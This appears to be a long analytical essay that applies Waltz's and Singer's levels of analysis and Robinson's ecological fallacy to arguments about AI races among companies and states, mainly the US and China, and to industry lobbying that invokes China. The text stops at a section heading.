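# Slippage between levels of analysis in arguments about AI races and catastrophe

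## What is a level of analysis, and what goes wrong when an argument switches levels?

A level of analysis is the scale at which someone explains an event. A historian can trace a war to the vanity of one king, to the politics of his country, or to the lack of any authority above the rival states that could have stopped them. Scholars of international relations have argued since around 1960 over how to choose between such explanations and whether they can be combined. The same problem arises in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), which tend to concern researchers, companies, governments and humanity, often within one paragraph.

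Many of these arguments are about a race, meaning a competition in which each side sets its pace mainly by the aim of getting there before the others. The competitors may be frontier companies (the companies, also called labs, that train the most capable AI models) or the countries where those companies work. The finishing line is usually superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics of the race propose either a pause, which is a temporary halt to some or all frontier AI development, or pacing, which slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. An opponent of a pause might reply with something like this invented but fairly typical speech:

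> If we (the company) pause, another lab will ship a better model by spring and take our customers. We (the country) can't risk a pause with China so close behind. Somebody is going to build superintelligence and set the rules for everyone else, and it had better be us (the country, or perhaps the company). Then we (humanity) get cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. So a pause is a mistake we (humanity) would regret for a very long time.

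In the second sentence, "that" refers to a company losing customers. If the other lab is also American, the United States has lost nothing, and its position against China is unchanged. The speaker may still have a case, for example if the pausing company were far ahead of every other American lab, but would have to make it. By the last sentence, the speaker is claiming that all of humanity would regret the pause, though the only loss described in detail is the company's loss of customers.

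Slippage means moving from a premise about one level to a conclusion about another without stating or defending the link. Every sentence in the speech, including its conclusion, could be true, but the speaker hasn't given a reason why each sentence follows from the one before.

### Waltz's three images

The usual scheme of levels comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he asked where philosophers and statesmen had located the major causes of war. He sorted their answers into three "images", which place the causes in human beings, in the way separate states are organized, or in the system that states form together. In the preface to the 2001 edition, he recalled that he had first used the phrase "levels of analysis", but his wife talked him out of it. People who think in levels, he wrote, easily come to believe they can choose whichever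 level suits them.

In the individual image, wars come from selfishness, misdirected aggression or stupidity, and the remedy is to educate or improve people. This approach keeps the people who give the orders in view. But Waltz pointed out that human nature lies behind Sunday schools and charities as well as wars, so it can't by itself determine which of them a society gets.

The state image attributes war to some defect inside a country. The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, for instance, advised rulers to keep peace among their subjects by finding them a foreign enemy. This image lets an analyst tell one country from another, but its adherents tend to trust good states too much. The English politician Richard Cobden said in 1849 that self-governing peoples had no disposition to war. A few years later England went to war with Russia, which had not attacked it, and by Waltz's account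 Cobden lost his seat for opposing the war.

On the system image, states fight because no higher authority stops them. Waltz took the reasoning from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Five hungry men agree to trap a stag, and a fifth of it would feed each of them. When a hare big enough to feed one man comes within reach, one of them grabs it and eats, and the stag escapes. He needn't be greedy or short-sighted to do this. He knows that everyone gains in the long run from keeping the agreement, but he also knows that if he lets the hare go, the man next to him may leave his post to chase it. An analyst who looked only at the men's characters would miss this reason for breaking the agreement.

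The sorting mattered to Waltz because a remedy has to fit the cause. A patient with infected tonsils, he wrote, gains little from a skillful appendectomy, and if war comes from the lack of any authority over states, then converting individuals won't accomplish much. Similarly, someone who blames an AI race on competition between companies but asks only for kinder chief executives has proposed a remedy that doesn't fit the cause they identified.

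He didn't think the system explained everything, though, and called it a permissive cause. The lack of a higher authority explains why war can break out at any time, while the acts of particular people and states explain why a particular war did. Similarly, weak policing makes bank robberies more common without making any given person rob a bank.

Critics have found fault even with this modest version. Suganami (2009), in *Understanding Man, the State, and War*, identified conceptual and logical errors in Waltz's reasoning for favoring the system image. Pechlivanis (2012), in *Anarchy and War*, summarizes one of the objections: the lack of a safeguard counts as permitting war only if the safeguard would rule war out, and no safeguard could do that, since civil wars happen even under governments. Pechlivanis also notes that although Waltz dismissed human nature as an explanation because it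 was the same in peaceful 1910 as in 1914, the lack of a world government was also the same in both years.

The claim that "competition forces everyone to race" to build AI is a permissive explanation. At best it explains why races are likely, not why a particular company began a particular training run in a particular month, so it can't settle whether that company could have done otherwise.

### Singer on "vertical drift"

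In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, J. David Singer (1961) complained that his colleagues hardly noticed they had to choose a level of analysis. He used the term "vertical drift" for the way they had "roamed up and down the ladder of organizational complexity", moving between the whole system, coalitions, nations, pressure groups, elites and individuals as the needs of the moment required.

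Singer compared levels of analysis to map projections because he didn't expect any level to give a true picture of everything. A Mercator map becomes more distorted away from the equator and a polar map becomes more distorted towards it, but either is useful to someone who knows where the distortion is.

Singer then compared two levels, the international system and the state. Someone who studies the whole system can see patterns that can't be found in any one country's archives, such as how coalitions form and dissolve, how long a distribution of power lasts, and whether it is stable. But at this level states begin to look alike. The analyst pictures them as billiard balls, all with the same aims, and exaggerates how much the system determines what they do. Singer added that such work yields only correlations, and that finding causes requires looking inside the states to trace how outside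 pressure turned into policy.

Someone who studies states one at a time gets that inside view, including who set a country's goals and what its officials believed about the other side. Singer rated this level much better than the system level for explanation and about equal for prediction. But its users tend to exaggerate the differences between countries, especially by attributing virtues to their own country and vices to the adversary. As evidence, he cited the major American textbooks since 1945, which he thought treated the Soviet Union with excessive attention and perhaps hostility.

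Both distortions have counterparts in talk about AI. One writer describes the United States and China as identical billiard balls rolling towards superintelligence, and another describes them as a careful democracy and a reckless autocracy. Each description may be partly right, but a writer who uses the first to show that the race is inevitable and then the second to show who ought to win it has switched levels.

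The most useful part of Singer's paper for AI arguments is near the end, where he states two propositions about the same events. The first, about the system, is that it tends to bipolarize, or split into two camps, when two of its most powerful members are in political conflict. The second, about a single state, is that a powerful state in conflict with another of roughly equal strength tends to press its weaker neighbors to join its coalition. Singer insisted that researchers have to verify each proposition by a different procedure and can't simply add the two together, even though they sound alike. Before combining them, he wrote, "a prior translation from one level to another must take place."

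He didn't work through the translation in this case, but it requires a further claim about how weak states respond to strong neighbors, and a defense of that claim. Even if powerful states always press their neighbors, the neighbors may refuse, play the two powers off against each other, or form their own bloc. The claim about states would then be true, but the system wouldn't split in two. The system could also split when the claim about states is false, because the neighbors may be so frightened that they sign up before anyone presses them.

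Some arguments do state the assumption that takes them from one level to another. Waltz describes an old example from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that people quarrel because passion overcomes their reason and wanted to reach a similar conclusion about states. To get there, Spinoza assumed that states resemble people in wanting to live and in failing to order their affairs consistently by reason. He also said where the resemblance stops. People have to combine under a government to survive because they sleep, fall ill and grow old, but a state can post guards all night and so faces no similar necessity. Readers may well reject Spinoza's assumption, but they can assess it because he stated it.

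Singer thought scholars could use different levels in different studies, as long as they knew what each choice implied and didn't switch levels in the middle of a study. He even allowed that a single model might one day cover both levels.

### Levels and units

It helps to distinguish the level of an explanation from the thing being explained. In *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"*, Yurdusev (2007, first published in 1993) objected that writers on international relations had widely treated the two terms as synonyms. For Yurdusev, the unit of analysis is the actor or object one studies, while the level of analysis is how one studies it, meaning the context in which one places it. A scholar can take a single state's foreign policy as the unit and still draw on the structure of the whole international system, such as a division between two great powers, to explain it.

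In an AI case, the unit might be one company's decision to train a larger model. The explanation might lie in a founder's convictions, pressure from investors, a government contract, or what companies abroad are doing. So an analyst can explain the decision by a rivalry between states without switching levels by mistake, provided they show how the rivalry influenced the decision, for example through the contract or an export rule.

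Yurdusev distinguishes philosophical, theoretical and practical levels, according to how abstract the work is, and counts Waltz's three images as units rather than levels. The distinction between what one studies and where one looks for the explanation works just as well with the more familiar levels.

Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, found a related ambiguity in the two founding texts. Waltz's images are places to look for causes, while Singer's levels are the entities that a study describes. Causes from several levels can be combined in one explanation fairly easily. For example, researchers predicting disputes between pairs of countries have used a single statistical model that includes both how democratic each pair is and how democratic the world is on average. Combining statements about different entities is much harder, and this is where Singer asked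 for a translation. Ray also points out that the international system has no purposes or goals of its own. Writers on AI could apply this point to races, which also have no goals and can't be given advice.

### A level for companies

Neither Waltz nor Singer gave companies their own level. This made sense for studying war, where an industry or a party mattered mostly through what it could get its government to do, so an analyst could treat it as part of the state. Other scholars have since wanted more levels. Yurdusev mentions a scheme by Hollis and Smith that puts the bureaucracy between the state and the individual, though he would classify bureaucracies, states and pressure groups together as groups. Ray quotes Vasquez's complaint that the classic schemes left out the pair of states, which had proved a much more productive level for studying how wars begin.

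Analyzing AI races requires a company level because frontier companies make many of the choices that race arguments are about. A company decides which model to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Its government can subsidize the work, buy the product, restrict the supply of chips or ban the work entirely, but it doesn't usually draw up the training plan. Companies and governments also have different stakes. A company that falls behind loses revenue, staff and investors, quite possibly to a competitor in the same country, in which case the country may be no worse off. A government that bans a dangerous product may ruin a company and make the country safer. An analyst who treats companies as part of the state will miss these differences, as the speech against a pause did when it moved from a company losing customers to a country losing to China.

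Singer wrote that many levels besides his two were available and that some might prove more fruitful, which leaves room for adding companies. He also thought the national state might eventually disappear as a significant actor. That looks premature, but he was right that new kinds of institution could come to matter. With companies included, there are four levels: the individual, the company, the state and the international system. Humanity belongs at the top of the scale, beside the international system. Everyone may bear the result of a race, but no institution makes decisions for the species, so a sentence in which humanity "chooses" nearly always needs a smaller subject.

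### Composition and division

The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole has a property because its parts have it. Every brick in a house may weigh less than three kilograms, but the house weighs more. The fallacy of division is the reverse mistake of inferring that the parts have a property because the whole has it. An orchestra can be deafening even though its triangle is barely audible.

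Neither inference always fails. A wall made only of red bricks is red, for example. Whether the inference holds depends on the property, and for social properties it depends a good deal on whether one party's gain comes at another's expense. Waltz quotes an 1868 letter in which John Stuart Mill reasoned that since A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, the sum of them must be a good. Waltz took this as a summary of the nineteenth-century liberal faith that private interests harmonize. Where they do harmonize, the inference from each to all is safe enough.

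Inferences from one state to all states, or the reverse, often fail for military security. Cobden pointed out that if every state doubled its armaments, no state would be more secure, and that if all of them halved their forces at the same time, none would be in danger. So even if extra arms would make one state safer, it would be a fallacy of composition to conclude that all states would be safer if they all added arms. Waltz thought Cobden was optimistic about the cuts because he ignored some inherent difficulties. His reply amounts to a warning against the fallacy of division, since a cut that would be safe for all states together may be quite unsafe for the one that goes first. Waltz added that if one major country turned pacifist, this might help peace or might hasten the next big war, depending on what the others did.

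People on opposite sides of the AI debate make these two mistakes. It is a fallacy of composition to argue that the world gains if all labs go faster because each lab gains by going faster. Someone who argues that a particular lab would gain by pausing, because the world would gain from a pause, commits the fallacy of division. Neither Waltz nor Singer wrote about AI, so these diagnoses, like that of the speech against a pause, apply their concepts to it.

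### Robinson's census figures

The best-known demonstration that facts about groups can mislead people about their members is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, by the sociologist Robinson (1950). Many well-regarded studies of crime, voting and birth rates had used correlations across areas because the researchers had no data on individuals. (A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 to +1.) Robinson asked whether correlations across areas could substitute for correlations across individuals. He used the 1930 United States census to calculate both for everyone aged ten and over.

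Of 13.2 million residents born abroad, 1.3 million were illiterate, or about 10 percent. Of 84.1 million born in the country, 2.6 million were illiterate, or about 3 percent. Among individuals, then, foreign birth had a weak positive correlation with illiteracy. But when Robinson compared the percentage of foreign-born people in each state with the percentage of illiterate people, the correlation was negative. It was more strongly negative when he compared the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions. For race and illiteracy, the correlation kept its sign but became much larger when he compared areas instead of individuals.

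| Cases | Foreign birth and illiteracy | Being Black and illiteracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | +0.118 | +0.203 |
| States | −0.526 | +0.773 |
| Nine divisions | −0.619 | +0.946 |

The counts were correct, and the discrepancy arose because immigrants tended to live in places where few people of any origin were illiterate. Two invented regions of 1,000 people each show how this works. In the north, 200 people are immigrants, of whom 20 can't read, and 800 are natives, of whom 8 can't. In the south, 20 people are immigrants, of whom 2 can't read, and 980 are natives, of whom 49 can't. In both regions one immigrant in ten is illiterate, a higher rate than among natives. Yet the north, with ten times as many immigrants, has 28 illiterate people in total, while the south has 51. A researcher who knew only the regional totals would conclude that immigrants are more likely to be literate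 than natives.

Those totals leave out how many people are both foreign-born and illiterate, and many different answers fit the same totals. Robinson gave the exact relation:

r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w

Here r_e is the correlation between areas, r is the correlation between individuals across the whole population, and r_w is the average correlation between individuals within each area. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly each trait clusters by area. r_e alone is not enough to calculate r, but r_e, r_w and the clustering together are. In Singer's terms, the equation is an unusually exact translation.

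The mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures later became known as the "ecological fallacy", a phrase Robinson didn't use. A Harvard Medical School news article about a reexamination of his study describes a public-health team that doesn't dispute his calculations but thinks researchers took the lesson too far and have since overemphasized individual-level data.

If countries with more AI investment had stricter safety rules, it wouldn't follow that the companies with the most investment were the most careful. Those countries might have adopted the rules because the companies had been careless.

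### Four questions

A reader can test an argument for slippage by asking who is choosing, what their options are, what they stand to gain or lose, and what connects the result of their choice to the level of the conclusion.

The speech against a pause starts with a choice facing a company, which in practice means its board or chief executive. The speaker offers them two options, pausing or carrying on, and leaves out pacing and promising to pause if the other labs do. At this point the stakes are the company's customers and perhaps its survival, and don't yet include curing diseases.

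To get from the company's loss to a loss for everyone, the speaker needs at least two more claims. The first would connect the company's loss to the country's position, for example by showing that the lost customers would go to a Chinese lab, or that no other American lab could take over the lead. The second would connect the country's position to everyone's health and income, and would have to address the possibility that the cures would arrive anyway, a few years later or from somewhere else. With those claims added, the speech might make a good argument.

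## Who is racing: countries, companies or people?

The speech against a pause assumed two races, one between labs and one between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also counts two races and calls both "barely controlled". Other writers think only the companies are racing, and that the race between countries is mostly a story the companies tell.

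In this debate, the race is often to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence. Spending a lot on AI doesn't necessarily make someone a racer, because the spending may have little to do with reaching either goal first. A country could, for example, compete hard to sell robots or cheap chatbots without racing to AGI or superintelligence.

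### Companies and the people who run them

The evidence of racing is strongest for companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason through a problem before answering. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that although OpenAI said little about its methods, the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which took the same approach, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it. So companies watch each other and change their plans in response. The four-month gap is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because DeepSeek's researchers may have been working on reasoning models before o1 came out.

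Investment suggests the same thing. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers in the hope of building AGI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Zhipu, one of China's leading labs, has raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But a company with no rivals might also build data centers if it expected huge demand. The spending amounts to racing only if the people who approve it think being first matters.

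Some of them evidently do. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote a pitch deck from the AI company Anthropic. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The rivals in that sentence are other companies. (The prediction looks doubtful so far, since Arbel and Tokson describe labs changing places on the leaderboards every month.)

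When executives address governments, the rivals they name tend to be Chinese. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). As in the speech against a pause, "us" could mean the company or the country. One pitch deck and a few public statements are a small sample, but executives would have reason to name whichever rival worries their audience.

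Individuals matter to the company race as well. Ferguson thinks there are only hundreds of elite engineers and data scientists, and when labs poach them from one another, ideas move too. He also blames the characters of the chief executives, and calls at least two of them egomaniacs. He may be right about them, but the man in Rousseau's story needn't be greedy to chase the hare, and a modest chief executive who expected competitors to keep going might set much the same pace.

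### The United States government

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Training frontier models takes enormous numbers of these chips, so a country that can't buy them should progress more slowly. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials initially worried about misuse of AI in general, but came to focus on what China might do if it reached AGI first. They decided to help American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down. In January 2025 Axios reporters who had spoken to Biden's senior officials wrote that every move was meant to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

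Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the controls to several officials whose earlier careers had overlapped. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. A policy attributed to "the United States" can depend on who happens to hold a few posts.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that Americans have come to believe in a race. The recommendation is much weaker evidence that the U.S. government was already racing, because the commissioners are unlikely to have recommended a government race to AGI if they thought one was under way.

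Officials in the second Trump administration often talk about winning the AI race, but they don't agree on what they would win. The 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and compares AI with the space race. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match people's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

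A government racing China to AGI would withhold its best chips, while one that wanted the world to depend on American technology would sell them. The Trump administration has done some of both. In 2025 it let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered national security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer that the government hasn't consistently been racing.

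The remaining controls are leaky. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reached Chinese companies and China's military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws. The Commerce Department has issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, since a Chinese company may be able to use a chip without owning it.

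The US government is trying to hold a rival back and to clear obstacles for American labs, but the labs decide how fast to develop AI. The government isn't a very large customer of theirs either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which is tiny compared with what investors have given the same companies.

### China's leaders, ministries, cities and companies

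China's leaders, officials and companies describe their aims quite differently from one another, but American arguments about the race often treat the country as a unitary actor, which has one set of aims and makes one decision.

China's leaders clearly want the country to be strong in AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. At a Politburo session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In Shanghai in July 2026 he presented China as the champion of a new global AI order and promoted open-source technology, as AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports. He also warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI, a phrase that analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect with a familiar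 domestic story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Xi evidently doesn't want China to fall behind again, but none of these statements makes superintelligence a national goal.

The ministries' plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and according to Transformer it focuses mainly on economic growth and the needs of an aging population. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term suggests something closer to "general-purpose". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) found officials intent on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer. Even on military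 AI, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) found considerable admiration for American leadership and more interest in catching up with the US than in overtaking it.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for a slowdown. It is evidence against the idea that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence. But a party that fears losing control of AI has reason to avoid a race as well as to worry about who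 wins.

Local officials have their own agendas. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that Chinese local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, while technology companies increasingly act as regulators alongside them. City officials who fund an AI project may want jobs or Beijing's attention, and may give little thought to the United States.

Within China, companies come closest to the American picture. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Such remarks give jacquesthibs the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Some scientists also differ from the American picture. Zhu Songchun, who leads an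 AGI institute in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to true AGI, because they think it would have to act in the physical world.

The claim that "China isn't racing to superintelligence" therefore fairly describes published state policy, but it is doubtful for several Chinese companies. Even the claim about state policy calls for caution because, as Abiri points out, policy deliberations in Beijing are opaque and scholars have to infer intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules.

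### "The most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, has made the best-known case against the idea that countries are racing. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) examines the story that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence and that the winner will keep a permanent lead. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that this story circulates almost entirely in the West and doesn't match how the Chinese talk about AI or develop it. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

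He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out more of the Chinese evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that the top leaders hadn't made it a national target, and that there was no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that the race to AGI was real, but that it was "being run between U.S. companies", which used the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

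Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. He and Loke also don't deny that the two countries are rivals, in AI and in much else. They claim only that one of the supposed competitors hasn't entered this particular race.

They wrote in 2025, before the *Qiushi* article and the recent talk of self-training models. A more basic difficulty is that the race between companies includes Chinese ones. A commentary from the Lowy Institute describes Chinese labs as "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones and probably well placed to follow closely if an American lab reached superintelligence. If OpenAI's leaders speed up because they fear that DeepSeek will catch them, the race is international, whether or not the Chinese government ordered it. It would still be a race between companies, though, and would not by itself show that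 the two states were racing.

### The case for a race between states

That case holds if both governments think AI will decide which of them is more powerful and act on that belief, even if Beijing doesn't want AGI. The American chip controls are hard to explain any other way. On the Chinese side, Amadori and colleagues list a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics and reports that the authorities have warned leading AI figures against traveling to the United States. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

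Abiri also finds signs that rivalry has softened Chinese regulation. The 2023 draft of China's rules for generative AI would have required companies to get licenses before offering a service. Officials dropped blanket licensing from the final version, which Reuters called "far less onerous", though they kept security assessments and strict rules on content. They could have made that change to help the domestic industry grow even if there were no race, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

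One point in Ó hÉigeartaigh's own work supports the other side. He notes that in any country, some people will want to win a race to superintelligence, while others will think this is fantasy but still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology. Both groups may support some of the same actions. A foreign government that sees new chip factories and subsidies can't easily tell which group is behind them and may prepare for the worse possibility.

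Published plans wouldn't reveal a secret program, but an all-out effort by the Chinese state would probably require it to gather computing power in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

Recent diplomacy between the US and China doesn't settle who is racing, because countries that are racing can still talk, as Washington and Moscow did throughout much of the Cold War. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but few details are public.

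This evidence clearly shows that the two states are rivals over AI, each trying to improve its position at the other's expense. It doesn't establish that they are racing to superintelligence, although such a race could well be forming.

### How company lobbying brings in China

Technology companies may be one reason Washington hears so much about a race with China, even if the clearest race is between companies. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to promote their policies. The Transformer article, by one of those co-authors, draws on the same research.

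In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The cost of licensing books and articles falls on a company. To show that this cost also threatens national survival, OpenAI would have to show that paying it would slow American AI enough to let China win.

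Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter chip controls. Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would like to sell them chips, so each position suits the company that holds it, though both may be sincere. Both companies accept that America must beat China, so that premise can't settle which of them is right about chip controls.

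Government officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Companies found those worries useful, but they didn't simply invent the rivalry and sell it to the government. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as vital to national security. Transformer's account gives think tanks and a foundation, Open Philanthropy, a large part in the Biden policy. Open Philanthropy funded two of those think tanks and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

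### Rules at home

Companies have used the race argument most effectively against domestic regulation, partly because such regulation shifts the argument from rival companies to rival countries. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to another American lab, but a law that binds every American lab equally removes that danger. An opponent of the law must then point to a competitor outside its reach, most obviously China.

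In 2024, for example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that year but didn't enact it. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to keep states from regulating AI development, partly because of its implications for foreign policy and national security.

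Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that to win the AI race, a country must give up safety rules that might slow it down. He accepts the race for the sake of argument and identifies three assumptions the belief depends on: the country's lead will last, the rules would slow its companies considerably, and going faster without them would make the country safer on balance. Abiri doesn't discuss levels of analysis, but these assumptions function as Singer's translation by connecting a burden on a company to the security of a state.

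He rejects all three. He argues that a lead would not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, though much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, and AI may differ. He also argues that deregulation would reduce safety by making cyberattacks easier, spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and removing the means of controlling more advanced AI.

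A supporter of racing can reasonably reply to the first point that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lead of a few months at the right moment might be enough. Arbel and Tokson take this possibility seriously but expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit the leader, and they think competitors such as China may have the advantage in those resources. The disagreement is then about how self-improving AI would behave, which is much more useful to argue about than whether regulation is patriotic.

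### The second image reversed

Waltz's second image traces war to the way states are organized. In *The Second Image Reversed* (1978), the American political scientist Peter Gourevitch argued that wars, foreign threats and world markets also help shape politics inside a country. In the classic example, Prussia kept a large army because its borders were exposed, and developed a powerful central state to support it. England's kings found it harder to justify such an army because the sea protected the country. Gourevitch added that outside pressure short of military occupation leaves a country some choice of response, so an analyst still has to find out which domestic groups won the argument and why.

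His idea fits China fairly well. *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* (Liu, 2026) argues that American containment is fueling Xi's plans for advanced technology. Containment can't have created those plans, since Xi was telling officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies in 2018, four years before the chip controls. But it may have strengthened the people who already favored self-reliance and weakened others. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

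Gourevitch's theory fits the United States less well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks later said that R1 showed the decision was right. The release can hardly have caused a decision made the same day, so the foreign threat gave deregulators a better argument for something they already wanted. Most plausibly, companies and officials inside the United States first promoted the idea of a race, and the government acted on it. American policy then put outside pressure on China, as the theory describes, and Americans could cite the Chinese response as proof that they had been right.

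### Self-interested and self-fulfilling claims

The lobbying record gives officials good reason to check what companies tell them about China. It doesn't show that the companies are wrong, because a self-interested warning can still be true. Rendall and colleagues allow that some promoters of the race believe what they say, while others may be inflating the threat. People who want stricter regulation in turn have a motive to doubt the race. The way to settle whether the warnings are accurate is to look at what Chinese leaders and companies are doing.

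Claiming that countries are racing can change what they do. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) already treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of danger. Arbel and Tokson explain how the story could produce the race through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another. American officials who believe China is racing restrict its access to chips and urge their own companies on. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to dominate China, so they spend more on AI, and the Americans take the spending as confirmation. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race even if it isn't racing now.

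Evidence about the race therefore goes out of date quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh could have been right in 2025 that China wasn't racing, and someone who repeated his claim in 2027 could still be wrong. By then, pointing out that Americans helped start the race wouldn't stop it.

Mistaking a company for a country could have the same effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* recalls AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that became better than any human at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with those of the United States, although DeepMind is a London lab with an American owner. If Chinese officials interpret the next breakthrough the same way, competition between companies could lead to a race between states that neither government planned.

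## If companies are racing, should their governments race too?

When companies race, their governments can race too by subsidizing data centers, removing regulations and holding back foreign competitors. But a government can also hold all its labs to the same safety rules, merge them, or negotiate limits with the rival government. The argument that the United States has no choice but to race depends on what superintelligence would do for the country that got it first.

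### The case for a national race

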